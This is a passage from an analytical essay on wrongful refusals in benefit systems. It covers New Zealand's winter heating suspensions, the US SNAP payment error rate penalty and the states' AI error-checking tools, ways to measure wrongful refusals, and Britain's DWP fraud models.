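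Automation probably carried out many of the suspensions, but it didn't cause the underlying mistakes. Under the ministry's plan, software would renew the benefits of people who reported no change and stop the benefits of those who did not reply, while staff would handle reported changes. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* explains that the software followed fixed rules and was not generative AI. A clerk applying the same law by hand would also have had to stop the heating payments. The backlog built up in the work done by staff. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), a union statement, blamed job cuts and described the law change as one "processed by real people". Software still made the backlog more harmful if it stopped payments on the due date without checking whether a reply was waiting, since a manager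 who saw a pile of unopened forms could have delayed the suspensions.

The ministry apologised quickly, but it had been slow to understand the problem. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, a critical account of the review, reports that an employee asked about the heating payments on 30 April, two days after they began. Over the next three months, staff, clients and MPs' offices kept asking about them. The ministry treated each query separately and answered that the system was working as the law intended. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August.

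After that, it became a political failure within days. The opposition demanded an apology from the prime minister on 18 August (Labour, *National bungles Winter Energy Payments*, 2026). Journalists reported the second error on 27 August, weeks after the government had apologised for the first (Oliver, *What's going on at the MSD?*, 2026). The prime minister apologised again, and the ministry's leaders answered questions from the press when the review came out (1News, *Full video*, 2026). All of them had a reason to hurry because a general election was due in November.

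New Zealand's case shows that governments cannot always ignore wrongful refusals. The checks were introduced to save money, much like Robodebt, but officials could not keep the resulting errors hidden for long. They still seem confident in the approach, since a further bill would extend the checks to more kinds of benefit.

### When scattered harm becomes public

The first people hurt in New Zealand were pensioners who had lost money for winter heating. Nobody had accused them of anything, and no politician wanted to argue that they didn't deserve the money. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, had called the parents fraudsters, so anyone who took their side risked defending a cheat. Many of the parents also belonged to ethnic minorities. Working-age claimants in New Zealand may have benefited from the pensioners' case, because reporters were already asking about wrongful suspensions when the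 backlog came to light. It is hard to know how long these claimants' losses would otherwise have gone unreported.

It also helped that the pensioners had all lost the same payment, for the same reason, in the same winter. Pensioners who compared letters could see that neither had made a mistake. Dutch parents received demands for different amounts, years and faults in their paperwork, so each could believe that the problem was their own. The first group of parents to get attention was an exception because they had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven and shared a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who could see what their cases had in common.

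Outsiders needed records to investigate further. New Zealand's ministry could not say at first how many people the backlog had affected, but it checked each of 51,000 files to find out and published the result. The Dutch tax office gave some parents copies of their own files with many pages blacked out, and journalists and a few members of parliament spent years obtaining the rest. In South Africa, the applicants used a lawsuit to put error and appeal rates before judges. But courts do not always help. For more than a decade, Dutch courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule, and each ruling against a parent made the next demand look more lawful.

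The cost of admitting the mistake may matter as much as sympathy, shared grievances and access to records, though there are too few cases to separate their effects. Repaying everyone affected in New Zealand cost roughly NZ$10 million at most, a small fraction of the savings the ministry expected. The South African government says that complying with the High Court ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. It is still fighting the ruling more than three years after the case began, although the applicants have lawyers, data and a judgment in their favour. The South African case shows that exposure alone may not be enough to get people paid.

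## American food assistance and the payment error rate

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps about 36 million people buy groceries. States run the programme, but for more than 50 years the federal government paid for all the benefits. Under a law passed in July 2025, a state that pays too many households the wrong amount will have to cover part of the cost of benefits, but a state that wrongly turns households away will owe nothing extra. Investigators reconstructed the Australian and Dutch cases after the damage was done, whereas researchers can observe how states respond to this penalty as it takes effect.

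### Cash welfare and churning

From 1973 the federal government had pressed states in a similar way to reduce errors in Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families. Reviewers checked samples of cases, and states that overpaid too much risked losing federal money. The measured error rate fell by about half within a decade. In *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983), Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued that the reviews penalised states for paying too much but not for refusing families who were entitled to benefits. States could therefore lower their error rates by demanding more documents and closing the cases of people who didn't produce them.

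The anthropologist Anna Lou Dehavenon documented families in New York City in the 1980s whose cases the city closed over a missed appointment or a late form, then reopened when they reapplied. This became known there as churning. The families had been poor enough to qualify all along, but they went without money in between.

Food stamps followed the same pattern in the 1990s, when many states made working households prove their eligibility every few months. Kabbani and Wilde (2003) found in *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program* that these frequent checks reduced both payment errors and the number of participants.

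More frequent checks can lower an error rate in two ways. A caseworker who sees new payslips every three months will notice a pay rise sooner, which makes payments more accurate. But some entitled households will miss a deadline and drop out, and if their benefits were the hardest to calculate, the rate falls even though caseworkers are no more accurate. Suppose a state pays out $100 million and $9 million of that is wrong, an error rate of 9 per cent. Families with irregular wages receive $20 million of the total and account for $4 million of the errors. If half of these families drop out because of the paperwork, the state pays $90 million with $7 million of errors, and its rate falls to 7.8 per cent.

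Churning still interrupts some people's payments. Guarino reports in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that this happens to about 200,000 of the 5 million people who use one benefits app each month, mostly while they are renewing their eligibility.

### What the rate counts

Each month, a state takes a random sample of households receiving SNAP and checks whether they were eligible and got the right amount. Federal staff recheck about half of those files, according to the Michigan government's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)*. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the total benefits issued.

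In the fiscal year ending September 2025, overpayments were 9.28 per cent of benefits and underpayments were 1.33 per cent, for a combined rate of 10.62 per cent after rounding. These figures appear in Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, an analysis from a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the new penalty. Most of the errors were honest mistakes, and in fiscal 2023 state agencies were responsible for more than half of the money overpaid.

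Because underpayments count, a state can't lower its error rate by cutting a large sum from every household's benefit. This makes the measure less one-sided than the savings target behind Robodebt, which didn't count false debts at all. The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, still said the 2025 rate showed "significant waste at the state level" (USDA, 2026), although about an eighth of the error was money that households should have received and didn't.

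The payment error rate excludes small errors. The cut-off was $57 in fiscal 2025 and rose to $58 the next year, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). Underpaying a family by $50 a month therefore doesn't affect the rate.

The payment error rate doesn't count wrongful refusals, however large. Suppose eleven households are each entitled to $300 a month. The state pays seven of them correctly, overpays one by $100, underpays one by $80 and overpays another by $40, which is too small an error to count. It wrongly refuses the eleventh. Its error rate is the $180 in counted errors divided by the $3,060 it paid out, or 5.9 per cent. If it had accepted the eleventh household but underpaid it by $80, the household would have been $220 a month better off, but the state's error rate would have risen to 7.9 per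 cent.

Some states have lowered their reported error rates by cheating. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which campaigns for stricter welfare rules, says the Justice Department found in 2017 that at least three states, including Alaska and Virginia, had falsified their error data. USDA could not report a national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because of data quality problems. The fiscal 2014 rate, which the Congressional Research Service (2018) gives as 3.66 per cent, may therefore have been too low, and part of the rise since then may reflect more honest counting. No state had to pay for benefits at that time, so states now have a much stronger incentive to falsify their data. These states hid the kind of error that overseers were counting, so tracking a type of error does not guarantee that it becomes visible.

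### The measure for refused households

States also sample the cases they have refused, suspended or closed, and USDA publishes the share with a mistake as the case and procedural error rate. In fiscal 2024 the national rate was 43.81 per cent, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07 per cent in South Dakota to 82.3 per cent in Georgia.

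USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that this rate also includes cases in which the state sent an unclear notice, acted late or broke a procedural rule. A household counted in it was therefore not necessarily entitled to benefits. In fiscal 2023 the overall rate was 44.5 per cent, but the decision itself was wrong in only 17 per cent of cases. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, treats the whole rate as wrongful refusals, which makes them look more than twice as common as they are.

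FRAC also points out an omission with the opposite effect. An applicant must usually complete an interview. If she can't reach a caseworker by phone, the state records that she failed to complete the interview, and the refusal counts as correct. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants is refused for not completing a step such as the interview, rather than for being ineligible. Some of them might have proved ineligible if they had finished, but the state doesn't determine whether they were.

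A state with an above-average case and procedural error rate must draw up a plan to correct it, but faces no fine comparable to the one for payment errors. The federal government also paid bonuses to states that performed well, including those with few mistaken refusals, until Congress abolished the bonuses in a farm bill in December 2018. The case and procedural error rate rose from 23 per cent in fiscal 2016 to about 45 per cent in fiscal 2023. The end of the bonuses does not fully explain this rise, because the largest recorded single-year jump, from 29 to 38 per cent, came in the fiscal year that ended three months before the bill became law.

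The figures from before the new penalty also show little sign that states were reducing one kind of error by making more of the other. The nine states with payment error rates below 6 per cent in fiscal 2025 had case and procedural error rates averaging about 30 per cent a year earlier, compared with about 55 per cent for the six states and the District of Columbia that had the highest payment error rates. Utah is the main exception, with a payment error rate of 5.54 per cent and a case and procedural error rate of 67.15 per cent. An agency with enough trained staff and working computers can apparently make fewer errors of both kinds. But a state in a hurry can still lower its payment error rate by making more case and procedural errors, because refusing people is quicker than training caseworkers.

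### The bill for a state

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gives states a strong reason to lower their payment error rates quickly. From 1 October 2027, a state's share of benefit costs will depend on that rate. A state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6 per cent, 5 per cent of benefits if it is at least 6 but below 8, 10 per cent if at least 8 but below 10, and 15 per cent if 10 or more. For the first year, states can use their rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026, as OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) explains.

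On the 2025 figures, 35 states would have to pay. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) counts six that would owe 5 per cent, 16 that would owe 10 per cent and 13 that would owe 15 per cent. Nine others have error rates below the 6 per cent threshold. The remaining six states and the District of Columbia have rates above 13.32 per cent, and the law gives them at least an extra year before they have to pay.

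Michigan's rate was 9.89 per cent, so the state would pay a tenth of its benefit costs. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate this share at about $300 million, which implies that benefits total about $3 billion a year.

| Michigan's payment error rate | State share | Approximate yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | nothing |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $150 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $300 million |
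| 10% or more (after any delay) | 15% | $450 million |

Michigan's payment error rate was 0.11 percentage points below the 10 per cent threshold, a margin of $3.3 million on $3 billion of benefits. With another $3.3 million in errors, the state could have owed an additional $150 million, or about $45 for each extra dollar paid wrongly. Because the rate comes from a sample, chance alone could push a state across a threshold. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warns that these rates can fluctuate significantly.

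In the hypothetical state, the error rate fell from 9 to 7.8 per cent because families dropped out, even though the state corrected no mistakes. Its share would still fall from 10 to 5 per cent, and its bill from $10 million to $4.5 million.

Near the upper limit, a state can owe less if it makes more errors. New York's rate was 13.18 per cent, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate its bill at $1.15 billion. If its rate had been only 0.15 points higher, the state would have owed nothing in the first year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 per cent, the largest improvement in the country, and as a result may owe about $100 million that it would have avoided at its old rate.

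The penalty has a reasonable purpose. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that the debate has overlooked the low-income households that improper payments affect most. Households typically have to repay an overpayment even if the agency caused it, so a family that gets $80 a month too much for half a year can end up owing $480. Preventing that mistake helps the family as well as the taxpayer. The objection is that the penalty applies to this error but not to the refusal of a family that was entitled to the money.

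### Paperwork came first

States could respond quickly by asking for more documents, which required no new software. Arizona began refusing applicants who couldn't prove who lived in their household, even when it had no reason to doubt them. Some applicants said they had been told to get someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived in their home. In the ten months after the law passed, the number of Arizonans receiving SNAP fell by more than half. The state has since withdrawn the household rule. Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew their eligibility twice as often as before.

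Nationally, more than 4.5 million people have left the programme. That number doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because the same law also extended work requirements and ended many immigrants' eligibility, and the government shutdown in autumn 2025 disrupted payments. Arizona had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before it began demanding more documents, so some people lost benefits because nobody answered the phone or processed their forms.

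Even so, Arizona is good evidence for the second premise, that agencies adapt to the errors they are punished for. It demanded proof of household membership from people it had no reason to doubt, and new eligibility rules can't explain that. A wish to save money immediately doesn't explain it well either, because the federal government pays the full cost of benefits until October 2027. The state's main gain was a lower bill later, through a better error rate and a smaller programme. Arizona's motive was fear of fines more than of public criticism, though the two are related, since a governor who has to find $200 million for food assistance will also have to justify it to the public.

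Once states start paying a share of benefits in October 2027, it will be harder to tell whether they refuse benefits to lower their error rate or to save money. A state with a 10 per cent share will save $10 for every $100 of benefits it refuses, whether or not the refusal was right. The period before the payments begin is therefore the best time to study the effect of the error rate itself.

### The AI tools

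States are also buying software to find errors before they pay. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested and features Rebecca Plevin, who investigated them for the news site Proof News. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* summarises her findings in four states. The bills in this table are Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates for fiscal 2028, based on the 2025 error rates.

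| State | Software | Error rate | Bill | Disclosed about wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, in use | 9.89% | $300 million | No rate disclosed |
| Nevada | SAS, in use | 6.22% | $50 million | State says no wrongful denials or delays |
| West Virginia | SAS, fully running by early 2027 | 6.69% | $30 million | No figures reported |
| Florida | $4 million approved | 12.97% | $900 million | No figures reported |

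The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies in a case before a caseworker approves it. In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. With the tool, he said, the department could scan every case "in a perfect environment" and concentrate on those most likely to raise the error rate. News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) also quotes him saying it could target the cases "most likely for fraud". But the payment error rate doesn't measure fraud, as the state says on its own website. A caseworker who takes a flag as a sign of fraud may treat an honest mistake more harshly.

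Knezek said the department had done 17,500 of these reviews in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports him adding that the tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 case reads. If the 1,500 were the cases with a suspected error, the tool flagged about one case in twelve, with an average error of about $100. If they were a separate batch, it found about $100 per case reviewed. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 each. The figure doesn't show how many of the potential errors a caseworker confirmed.

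In a July letter, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan requested records of the wrong outputs from the state's AI tool, its accuracy for people with limited English, and how many of the cases it reviewed ended in approval, refusal or a changed amount. The group also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its conclusion. Federal guidance requires USDA to review and approve machine learning tools for assessing SNAP benefits before a state uses them, and the group wants to know whether Michigan got this approval. The group has reason to be suspicious after the MiDAS scandal.

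Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the analytics company SAS that gives each potential error a risk score, so that workers can start with the most likely ones. SAS says the system helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. Judging by its estimated bill, Nevada has a programme of about $1 billion a year. It needs to remove a little over $2.2 million of errors a year to get below the 6 per cent line, which would save it about $50 million. If it kept preventing $130,000 of overpayments a month, and all of them were large enough to count, it would get about 70 per cent of the way there.

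Nevada also says the software has not led to any wrongful denials or delays, which is a stronger claim than the other states have made. To support it, the state would have to show that it rechecked whether the flagged households that lost benefits were entitled to them. A lack of complaints would not be enough, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same software. Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that Florida's Republican leaders added $4 million for an AI contract to the state budget just before finalising it. Seven members of Congress wrote in August that they understood the urgency but were concerned about spending the money on "relatively unproven technology". SAS uses the penalty as a selling point, and opened its announcement of the Nevada contract by warning that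 states with payment error rates above 6 per cent would be "on the hook for billions of dollars".

### What officials say in reply

Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that caseworkers, not the software, make the decisions. Erin Stover, a spokesperson for Michigan's health department, told Proof News that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". This differs from MiDAS, which could accuse someone of fraud without any employee opening the file. As with any human sign-off, whether this protects applicants depends on how much time the caseworker has and how much of the evidence she can see.

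Early checks can also help applicants. The payment error rate includes underpayments, so a state trying to lower it has a reason to find families who are about to receive too little. A review before approval can correct the amount before the family goes short. It can also spare another family from having to repay money it has already spent on food. However, Nevada's results are all overpayments, and Michigan's $150,000 isn't split into overpayments and underpayments. If a third of the errors MiCARA found were underpayments, publishing that figure would be the department's easiest answer to its critics.

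The software could cause wrongful refusals even if caseworkers never follow its advice blindly. Suppose it flags a woman's application because her latest payslip is much lower than the one before. The caseworker reasonably asks for a letter from her employer, who takes three weeks to write it. By then the deadline has passed, and the state has refused her application for missing documents. A human made the decision, there was no overpayment, and the file might not even show that the request began with a flag. No one has shown that this is happening in these states, but it is the most likely way for such a tool to add hidden errors. If it does happen, it would support the fourth premise, that automation makes errors harder to attribute.

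### Signs of a shift towards wrongful refusal

The fiscal 2025 error rates can't show how states responded to the penalty, because most of the decisions they cover predate the law. USDA must finalise the fiscal 2026 payment error rates by the end of June 2027. If a state's payment error rate falls, the next check is the share of its refusals in which the decision itself was wrong, which was 17 per cent nationally in fiscal 2023. A rise in that share, especially in states that had been just above one of the law's penalty thresholds, would be strong evidence that they had moved errors from payments to refusals. If both the payment error rate and the share of wrong refusals fell, the penalty would have made these agencies more accurate, and the claim would have failed its best test so far. The overall case and procedural error rate is too crude, because a state could lower it by sending clearer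 letters while refusing more people who are entitled to benefits.

Even the narrower figure would not count the woman waiting for her employer's letter if the caseworker had followed the rules. States would also need to report how many people they refuse for missed interviews or missing documents, and how many of those people reapply and qualify within a few months. A rise in the second number would suggest that the state had cut off people who were entitled to assistance all along, as New York did in the 1980s.

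Separating the software's effect from the paperwork's will require comparing states. Nevada and West Virginia allow a small comparison because both had error rates just above 6 per cent and bought the same product, but West Virginia's won't be fully running until early 2027. If refusals for missing documents rose in Nevada after the software arrived, and in West Virginia only once its own system was running, the software would be a likely cause. If they rose in both states at the same time, the penalty or the new eligibility rules would be a better explanation.

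## Counting the errors that nobody reports

Few agencies count wrongful refusals properly, so it is hard to tell whether American states now refuse food assistance to more people who qualify for it. An agency could count these errors by re-examining some of the cases it refused, studying its appeals, paying or releasing some people at random, or checking whether its human reviewers read the files they approve.

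### Re-examining refusals

The most direct method is to pick refused and closed cases at random and have a different official decide each one again. Suppose an agency refuses 50,000 claims a year and re-examines 1,000 of them. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrongly refused, the best estimate for the year is 10,000 wrongful refusals, give or take about 1,200. At 40 minutes a case, the re-examination takes one person about four months.

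The sample's main advantage is that it includes people who never complained. But a reviewer who reads only the file will confirm nearly every refusal for missing documents, because the documents are still missing. She has to contact the claimant, which costs much more, and some claimants won't answer. The method also misses people who gave up before applying, and it provides little information about small groups. If one refusal in 50 involves someone who speaks little English, the sample will contain only about 20 such people. American states already sample their refusals in food assistance, but the resulting case and procedural error rate counts unclear letters and missed deadlines along with wrong decisions.

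Audits of refusals can also change an agency's decisions. In the earlier threshold example, a 0.1 chance of blame for a wrongful refusal and a 0.9 chance for a wrongful payment led managers who cared only about blame to set a threshold of 0.1. If audits raise the chance of blame for a wrongful refusal to 0.45, the threshold becomes:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.9) ≈ 0.33

The 1,000 claimants who each have a 20 per cent chance of being ineligible now fall below the threshold. The agency pays them all and makes about 200 wrongful payments instead of about 800 wrongful refusals.

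Such an increase would take a lot of auditing if managers were blamed only for the individual errors that auditors found. The agency would have to re-examine about 39 per cent of its refusals to reach 0.45, and about 14 per cent just to get these 1,000 people paid. The sample of 1,000 refusals covers only 2 per cent, but it could be enough if legislators held managers responsible for the estimated 10,000 wrongful refusals rather than for the 200 that the reviewers found. Legislators could do this only if the agency published the estimate.

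### Reversal rates on appeal

Agencies already learn about some wrongful refusals from appeals. The reversal rate, the share of appeals that claimants win, is easy to calculate, but it can be badly misleading when few people appeal.

Two hypothetical agencies each refuse payments to 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and a tribunal decides every appeal correctly. The first agency makes appealing difficult, so only 20 of the wrongly refused people and 5 of the others appeal, and its reversal rate is 80 per cent. The second makes appealing easy, so 150 of the wrongly refused people and 350 of the others appeal, and its reversal rate is 30 per cent. Both rates are higher than the true error rate of 20 per cent. The first agency could also say truthfully that the tribunal overturns only 2 per cent of its refusals, although 180 wrongly refused people never got their money.

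Tribunals make mistakes too, so a reversal rate depends partly on the tribunal as well as on the decisions it reviews. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviews research on how governments try to improve officials' decisions. One study it cites found that the American immigration appeals board deferred more to judges when its workload was heavier. Another found that people in disability cases were more likely to appeal against harsh judges, but that the appeals body was not disproportionately likely to reverse the judges whose decisions were furthest from the norm.

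Appeals are more useful for exposing a faulty rule, such as income averaging, than for counting the people it harmed, as long as the agency learns from the rulings. Ho and Sherman mention an American hearing office where judges said their decisions improved after they began receiving summaries of court rulings twice a year.

### Paying or releasing people at random

Re-examining a file can show whether someone was entitled to a benefit, but not whether a detained defendant would have come to court. To find that out, a court has to release some people it would otherwise have held. Suppose a court normally detains 2,000 people a year whose risk scores are just above the threshold, and it releases 100 of them at random. If 90 come to their hearings and commit no crime, probably between 1,700 and 1,900 of the 2,000 would have done the same.

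This is the most direct measure of needless detention here, but the other ten people may have harmed someone, and a victim could reasonably ask why the court was experimenting. One killing would probably end the programme. A court can reduce the danger by including only people with minor charges, but it then learns nothing about people with more serious ones.

In a benefit system, the main cost of counting unreported errors is money. An agency can pay a random sample of the claims its software flagged and check them fully afterwards. It can also investigate a random sample of the claims the software let through, to find out how much fraud the software misses.

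Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lacked such a sample when it estimated fraud in its advances to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department had no formal programme of random enquiries, so it could not measure the fraud precisely. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the department's estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and up to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so the fraud may have fallen sharply or not at all.

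### Timing the reviewers

When a person has to approve what software recommends, the system usually records when she opened the file and when she approved it. With little effort, an overseer can compare that interval with the time a proper review takes, and can do so for every case. In Michigan, such records showed that the software had closed fraud cases within seconds of an employee opening them.

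Measuring review time won't catch a reviewer who studies a score for half an hour without being able to see the evidence behind it. It may also cast suspicion on an experienced official who correctly clears a simple case in one minute. Re-examining a random sample of approvals as well helps. If this finds errors in 12 per cent of the quick approvals and 3 per cent of the slow ones, the reviewers are probably rushing. If an entire office spends five minutes on a 40-minute check, the manager who set the workload is more to blame than the people who signed.

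Reviewers who know about the timer can leave a file open while they have lunch. Ho and Sherman found that monitoring often works at first and then weakens. Smartphone monitoring nearly doubled the rate of clinic inspections in politically competitive parts of Pakistan, but the effect seems to have faded. In India, local administrators undermined a nurse attendance scheme by letting nurses claim more and more exempt days. Monitors from outside the organisation generally did better than supervisors, which is a reason to give outsiders access to the timing records.

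### The veterans' appeals board

Ho and Sherman concluded that continuous methods, such as monitoring and peer review, seem to improve decisions more than audits and appeals do. In a randomised trial, food safety inspectors who took part in weekly peer review became more accurate and consistent, even when they later worked alone. But there were few rigorous studies, and most of the best ones concerned health care, education and job training.

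The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over American veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of lawyers there reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the veteran received the decision. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied the programme using records of nearly 600,000 cases.

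The Board reported that 94 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Even at that rate, about 5,100 of the 85,000 decisions it issued in one year would have been faulty. But the study concluded that the figure was wrong. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the reviews, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, 2019). Ho and Marcus wrote in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of its performance.

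One weakness of such a programme is that the agency can decide what to count. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Board checks its monthly samples for certain types of error that it defines itself. An agency can get a high score by defining errors narrowly. GAO also found that the Board had not fully assessed why its most common errors occurred. Judges also can't learn from reviews if the agency doesn't share the results. Ho and Sherman cite an inspector's finding that the Social Security Administration did not tell most of its judges the results of the reviews of their decisions.

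These problems matter for proposals that would reward agencies for auditing their software. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that American courts should defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a good reason to look for errors, but somebody else would have to set the standards, because otherwise an agency could win deference with a figure like the Board's 94 per cent.

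### Using the error profile as evidence

Cofone and Strandburg propose a way for overseers to use error counts to decide which systems need closer scrutiny. They treat an agency as an agent of the public that may put its own interests first when it designs a system and when it decides what to reveal. For example, it may work hard to prevent the errors that people will notice and neglect the rest. Automation doesn't remove this temptation, because someone still has to design or buy the software.

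The public can examine a system's error profile even though it can't watch the design process. The profile shows how the system's mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives, and among groups of people. Cofone and Strandburg would require one for every system that makes important decisions, along with figures on how its decisions differ between groups.

If a system makes few errors of either kind for any group, they see little reason to suspect its designers. If it makes many of both kinds, the agency should have to explain why it uses such a poor tool, although a rough system may be good enough for a first screening. For systems in between, an overseer should look for lopsided errors, which an overall figure can hide. In one of their examples, a system is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but 97 per cent for one group and 65 per cent for another. For those figures to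 hold, the second group would have to make up about 22 per cent of the cases.

Lopsided errors create a presumption, though not proof, that an agency has served itself, and the agency must rebut it. If its explanation is unconvincing, it has to disclose more. It might first describe its data and what the model is meant to predict, and later release test results or parts of the code. Cofone and Strandburg consider the lack of an error profile a warning sign, and suggest that lawmakers might ban a system until it has one. When nobody knows which decisions were right, large differences in outcomes between groups can create the same presumption.

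An overseer should look at error rates as well as raw counts. If 950 of 1,000 claimants are entitled and the software misjudges 4 per cent of both the entitled and the ineligible, it makes 38 wrongful refusals and 2 wrongful payments, but only because most claimants are entitled. The profile is also only as accurate as the data behind it, so the proposal depends on methods such as random re-examination.

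### Gaming and trade secrets

Agencies often say that if they reveal how a system works, people will game it. Knowing an error rate doesn't help anyone cheat, so this is no reason to withhold the profile. For more detailed disclosures, Cofone and Strandburg argue that serious gaming is possible only if four conditions hold: the system relies on an imperfect substitute for what it is meant to measure, people can change the feature it uses, they can do so with little effort or expense, and the change improves their result without making them more eligible.

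Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people who are committed to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a weekend. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone will do that just to get the job. Accurate systems are therefore usually hard to game, and gaming can't do much further damage to very inaccurate ones. The objection that disclosure invites gaming is strongest for systems of moderate accuracy, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that some of these should stay partly secret. An auditor or a court could still examine them.

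Disclosure can also help honest people correct mistakes. The student in the Robodebt example could have sent in her payslips if she had known that the department would spread her wages over the whole year. A cheat probably couldn't have used the same information.

The other common objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Secrecy can encourage innovation by giving a company time to recover its investment before competitors copy its product. But if an agency builds its own software, taxpayers have already paid for it, so there is no investment to recover. If a company builds a system to order, the price can cover development. The argument is more plausible for software that a company sells to many customers, but even then, a competitor can't learn how to build the software from its error rate. Auditors can inspect the more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement.

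Auditors may have their own reasons to hide errors, though. In the Indian state of Gujarat, companies paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors routinely underreported it. Ho and Sherman describe a two-year trial in which a central fund paid the auditors instead. These auditors reported more honestly, and more plants reduced their pollution.

### When lopsided errors are justified

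Some systems should make more of one error than the other. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of food assistance, where refusing a family that needs it almost certainly does more harm than paying one that doesn't. If it does four times as much harm, the right threshold for refusal is an 80 per cent chance of being ineligible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants have a 10 per cent chance of being ineligible and the other 100 have a 70 per cent chance. The agency should then pay all of them, even though about 160 will be ineligible.

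| Threshold | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals | Total harm (one wrongful payment = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 | 210 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 0 | 160 |

With the higher threshold, the agency pays everyone, so all its errors are wrongful payments, but it does less harm. A rule that penalised any system whose errors were mostly of one kind would push the agency towards the more harmful threshold. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the agency could state that it considers a wrongful refusal four times as harmful as a wrongful payment, and an overseer could check that this leads to a threshold of 0.8.

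The same check would expose an agency that had set its threshold at 0.1 out of fear of blame. That threshold makes sense only if a wrongful payment does nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and few agencies would want to argue that in public. An agency could still invent a ratio to fit the threshold it had chosen, so it should have to state the ratio before it starts using the system.

A good reason to accept more of one kind of error may not justify how those errors fall on different groups. Missing a case of child abuse can be disastrous, so software that looks for abuse should probably raise some extra false alarms. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that agencies have more data on poor families, who may therefore receive more of the false alarms. The danger to children doesn't explain why poor families should receive more of them than wealthier families.

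### What Britain has published

The DWP publishes estimates of both kinds of error for its benefits as a whole. It overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25 and underpaid £4.9 billion, according to Beyond the Vote's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). Mistakes by officials accounted for £1.0 billion of the overpayments and £1.2 billion of the underpayments, but a committee of MPs found that the department had not published an analysis of their causes (February 2026 report, summarised by Beyond the Vote). The department has disclosed much less about its models' errors.

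The Department for Work and Pensions' best-known model gives each request for a Universal Credit advance a risk score, based on past fraud, and sends those above a threshold to staff, as Counsel explains. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected about 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per request. These figures don't show how many of the people rejected should have received the money. The department's own equality analysis found that the model was biased by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

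The department used to suspend the claims of people its software flagged while officials investigated. It no longer does so routinely, after complaints from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. People notice when their money stops, so they could report this harm without knowing how the model worked.

The department also runs a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. Since August 2022 the department has carried out 1.15 million reviews and saved £581 million, about £505 per review. It plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on the programme. The savings figure doesn't show how many people lost money they were entitled to. CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* adds that the department did not record how long it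 took to contact people under review.

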